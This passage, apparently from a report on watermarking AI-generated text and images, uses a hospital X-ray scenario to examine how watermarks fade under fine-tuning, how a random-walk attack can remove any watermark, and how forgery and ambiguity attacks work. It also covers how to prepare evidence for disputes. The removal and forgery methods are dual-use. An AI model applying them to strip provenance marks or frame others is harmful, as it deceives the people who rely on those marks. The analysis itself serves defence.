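The secret experts seem to last much longer than OpenMark, but the two were tested on different models, trained on different text. The distilled green list also did better in the second test, which suggests that test was easier. In each test, the new method still clearly outlasted the older ones.

Xue and colleagues traced the fading to the text used for fine-tuning. Ordinary text contains many tokens that aren't green, and learning to predict them weakens the model's preference for green ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on marked text instead, the watermark survived.

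How well a watermark survives fine-tuning also depends on what the model is writing. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned models marked with OpenStamp on a set of instructions and answers. The detector still caught essentially every marked news text, but only 70% of one model's answers to instructions and 45% of another's. With the distilled green list, the detection rates for the first model were 95% for news and 9% for answers. A hospital that shares a model for writing radiology reports should therefore test the watermark on radiology reports, after the kind of fine-tuning it expects the company to do.

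Compressing a model to save memory reduces detection less. When te Lintelo and colleagues stored the weights with only four bits each, they still detected the mark in 86% to 90% of texts. After another language model paraphrased the texts, they detected it in only 57% of those from one model and 35% of those from the other. OpenStamp, which was designed to withstand paraphrasing, detected 91% and 79% in its own tests.

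Even a badly faded mark can be useful if the hospital has many texts from the same source. Suppose OpenMark now detects only 17% of them. It would flag about 170 of 1,000 reports, compared with about 10 if the reports came from an unrelated model. That would be strong evidence, provided the false positive rate is about 1% for radiology reports.

### Why no watermark can withstand every editor

A company that has only the outputs may also be able to remove a watermark, given enough time. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that this is possible for any watermark, even one with a secret key, if the attacker has two things:

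- **A way to judge quality.** For any request x and output y, the attacker can calculate a score Q(x, y) that measures how well y answers x.
- **A way to make small random changes.** Each change has a reasonable chance of keeping the quality as high as before, and enough of these changes can lead from any good output to any other.

The attacker starts with a marked output y₀ and repeatedly changes a small part of it at random, keeping each change only if the result is at least as good as before. This process is a random walk. After enough steps, the output no longer depends on y₀, just as the order of a well-shuffled deck of cards no longer depends on its original order.

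The final output y_t therefore has no connection with the secret key. If ε is the detector's false positive rate, it flags any output unconnected with the key with a probability of at most ε, so

P(the detector finds no watermark in y_t) ≥ 1 − ε

The owner can't escape this by making the detector more sensitive, because it would then flag more innocent outputs as well.

The proof works because the attacker doesn't have to preserve the output's content. A student who wants to hide that a model wrote an essay can use another essay that makes different points, as long as it would get the same grade. Similarly, the company can use any realistic synthetic X-ray with a nodule in a known place.

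Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks. A score above about 1.6 would count as a detection at a 5% false positive rate. The attack lowered the average scores from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones, but this comparison covered just the texts on which the attack had worked.

The theorem has limited practical force. It doesn't give the number of steps the walk needs, which the attacker has to know at least roughly. It also assumes a perfect judge of quality. A company could use its own nodule detector and a program that scores realism, but both would make mistakes, which could add up over thousands of changes. The company would also have to repeat the process for each of perhaps 100,000 X-rays, and it might be cheaper to train a generator on real scans.

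The theorem rules out what Zhang and colleagues call a *strong* watermark, which nobody can remove without noticeably lowering quality. A *weak* watermark, which survives only certain kinds of editing, can still identify images that someone copies unchanged or changes only a little, and many people who misuse a file won't take the trouble to do more.

They expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve, because better models can judge quality more accurately. A very capable model could also follow a request with so many conditions that only one good answer exists, which would leave no room for a watermark.

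### What a provable watermark has to assume

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about attackers who have the weights. Its scheme makes small random changes to the numbers that a language model adds to the scores of possible next tokens. To remove the watermark, an attacker would have to reverse those changes without knowing what they were.

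Suppose there are n such numbers. The unmarked model is a point w* in n-dimensional space, and the marked model is a nearby point w. The attacker can see w but has no idea in which direction w* lies. If the attacker moves a distance r in a random direction, the typical movement towards or away from w* is only about

r / √n

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, √n is about 179, so the attacker would have to change the model about 179 times as much as the owner did to have a similar effect on the watermark. A change that large would probably ruin the text.

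This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the attacker can recognise a good output and keep trying. The 2024 proof instead assumes that the attacker knows only what the marked model reveals about the unmarked one, and that any remaining uncertainty follows a normal distribution centred on the marked model. The paper concedes that no watermark can stop an attacker who knows enough to train their own unmarked model.

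In practice, an attacker often has other clues to how an unmarked model would behave. Ordinary human writing is one, which may be why fine-tuning weakens so many text watermarks. The 200 real images in Lukas and Kerschbaum's attack provided a similar clue.

Bakshi and colleagues point out that the scheme favours the same tokens whatever the text is about, so someone who studies enough outputs could work out which ones. Xue and colleagues note that many public language models normally lack the set of numbers that the scheme changes. The owner would have to add it, and an attacker could find and remove it. Yet the scheme did quite well in tests by Bakshi's group. After the fine-tuning on instructions, its mark was still detectable in 71% of the first model's answers, about the same as OpenStamp, and in 59% of the second's, better than OpenStamp.

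### Forged marks

A forger either puts the hospital's watermark on something the hospital's generator didn't make, or makes marked images in order to blame someone else. Anyone who has the generator can easily do the second. For example, a former employee with a grudge could run the company's copy at home and post X-rays online that carry the company's genuine fingerprint.

Pang (2024) warns in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* that common design choices leave text watermarks open to attack. For example, a watermark that survives editing also survives edits that change the meaning. Someone could change a few words in a marked report so that it describes a tumour instead of healthy lungs, then blame the hospital's model for the mistake.

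A forger without the generator could try to learn what the watermark looks like. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that an attacker with at least 400 labelled examples could tell marked images from unmarked ones more than 90% of the time. With 100 or fewer, the attacker couldn't do so reliably if the message had 40 bits or less. The unmarked examples came from the original generator, which is another reason for the hospital to keep that version private. Recognising a watermark would help a forger copy it, but might not be enough.

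The company might also accuse the hospital of forgery, because the hospital has the decoder and the list of fingerprints and can make another copy with the company's fingerprint. If a hospital employee reports finding marked X-rays on a website, the company can reasonably ask how anyone knows the hospital didn't make them. The hospital should have someone independent save the page and the files before it runs its own test.

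### Ambiguity attacks

A dishonest recipient can also leave the hospital's mark in place and claim to have found a mark of its own in the model. This is called an *ambiguity attack* because both parties then have apparently valid evidence that the model is theirs.

Ong, Chan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, on an older method that hides a message in the weights. The owner reads the message by multiplying some of the weights by a secret matrix and counting each positive result as a 1 and each negative result as a 0. An attacker can choose a false message and calculate a different matrix that produces it from the same weights. The matrix contains far more numbers than the message has bits, so there are many solutions. In tests on two GANs, the real and false messages both came out without error,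 and the attacker hadn't changed the model.

The same trick could work with a watermark in the images. Once the company has the generator, it could train its own decoder to output a message of its choice for any X-ray the generator produces. A matching message therefore proves little unless the decoder existed before the dispute.

Ong and colleagues proposed a mark that is harder to counterfeit. Some layers of a GAN multiply each channel by a scaling factor, and the owner trains the signs of these factors to spell out a message, with plus for 1 and minus for 0. Their smallest GAN had room for 448 bits. The message survived further training and an attempt to overwrite it with a new watermark. Because the method of reading the signs is fixed, an attacker can insert another message only by changing the signs themselves. Randomly flipping 10% of them worsened the FID from 26 to 91, but a more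 careful attacker might do less damage to the images.

Reading the signs requires access to the weights, so Ong and colleagues added a trigger that makes the generator draw a logo, which the owner can check for remotely. The owner would use the logo as initial evidence when asking the authorities for access to the weights. In their tests, writing a new watermark over the old one badly damaged the logo, so a suspect might pass the remote check and never have their weights examined.

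### Preparing the evidence before a dispute

The hospital can answer many of these objections if it prepares before it shares the generator. It could put the decoder, the message for each recipient and the matching threshold into a file, calculate the file's hash, and deposit the hash with a notary or a timestamping service. The hash reveals nothing useful about the watermark. In a dispute, the hospital can produce the file and show that it hasn't changed since the deposit.

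This defeats a company that invents its own watermark after receiving the generator. It also stops the hospital from trying different decoders until one gives a match. But the hospital should deposit only one message for each recipient and disclose everything it deposited, since every extra decoder makes a chance match more likely.

An early date shows who had the key first, but not necessarily who made the generator. The hospital should also keep its training records and the unmarked weights so it can show how it developed the generator. A company that received a finished file would have trouble inventing a convincing history.

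Someone neutral should run the test, such as an independent expert who keeps the decoder confidential. If the hospital publishes the decoder to prove its case, other recipients can use it to remove or imitate the watermark. If the hospital keeps it secret and runs the test itself, the company has to take the hospital's word for the result. To guard against bias, a second person could mix the suspicious X-rays with several hundred unmarked ones and give the expert the unlabeled set.

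The parties should also agree how to measure the error rate, because it depends on which innocent material they use. Te Lintelo and colleagues first set their threshold using only text from the unmarked version of the model, aiming to flag 1% of innocent texts. For one model, the detector then flagged 4.7% of texts written by people. They fixed this by testing four kinds of innocent text and using the strictest threshold, but the detector still flagged up to 5.5% of the unmarked model's texts when that model always chose the most likely next word.

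OpenStamp has a similar weakness, so an expert could report how often the test was wrong on particular collections of text, but couldn't give one error rate for all text.

For X-rays, the expert should edit the innocent images in the same ways as the suspicious ones before measuring the error rate. A known error rate could also make the evidence easier to use in court, because it is one of the factors the US Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) for deciding whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to admit.

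### What a match proves

A threshold of 41 matching bits out of 48 gives a false positive rate of one in 3.2 million, so the earlier search of 10 million images would produce about three false alarms. If one of the images really did come from the hospital's generator, any particular match would have only about a 25% chance of being the real one. The hospital's chance of being wrong about that match would therefore be about 75%, not one in 3.2 million. Raising the threshold to 44 bits would raise the chance that a match is real to about 99%.

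The hospital can be much more confident in a match if it already had other reasons to suspect the image. For example, if the start-up that hired the company's engineer is selling the X-rays, 41 matching bits would be very strong evidence.

Even a certain match answers only the first question in the table, or the first two if every recipient has a different fingerprint.

| What the hospital may need to show | What the match contributes | What else would help |
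|---|---|---|
| The image came from a marked copy | Direct evidence, unless someone forged the mark | The deposited key and an independent test |
| It was the company's copy | Direct evidence, if each copy has its own fingerprint | A record of who received which copy |
| The company itself made or released the image | Very little | Access logs, emails and witnesses |
| The company made it after the end date | Nothing | File dates and computing bills |
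| The company used it for another product | Nothing | Training records and an audit |
| The agreement forbade that use | Nothing | The contract and any written consent |

The hospital should expect to find marked X-rays in the company's own files, because it gave the company permission to make them. A marked X-ray on a stranger's website is more suspicious. The company may have sold it, but it's also possible that a subcontractor leaked it, a hacker stole it, or an engineer showed it in a conference talk without realising that this was forbidden.

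The wording of the contract determines how many of these gaps matter. Under the draft agreement, the company breaks the redistribution clause if it sells the X-rays. If a hacker stole them, the company probably hasn't broken that clause, but it may have broken the security clause by leaving the files unencrypted. The hospital could make its case easier by adding a clause that requires the company to investigate and explain any image found elsewhere with the company's fingerprint. The company has the logs and knows who used the generator, so it can find out what happened more easily than the hospital can.

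### What a missing mark proves

A missing watermark usually proves much less than a match. The hospital can estimate how much by dividing the chance that the detector misses a marked text by the chance that it correctly clears an unmarked one:

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

For a text from an unmodified OpenMark model, this ratio is 0.08 / 0.99, or about 0.08, so finding no watermark would cut the odds that the text came from the model to about a twelfth of what they were. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, the ratio is 0.83 / 0.99, or about 0.84, so a missing watermark hardly changes the odds. If someone has deliberately removed the watermark, the hospital can learn almost nothing from its absence.

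The absence of a watermark in the company's images is therefore not enough to clear the company or to prove tampering. The images may come from a different generator, or from a successor model that never learned the watermark. If the hospital allowed the company to fine-tune the generator for its customers' machines, that training may have unintentionally weakened the watermark. To show a breach of the watermark clause, the hospital would need evidence of a deliberate attempt to remove the watermark, such as code written to do so or messages discussing it. The hospital could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the company to send sample images after each round of fine-tuning. It could then check whether the watermark is still readable and, if it isn't, supply a newly marked copy of the generator.
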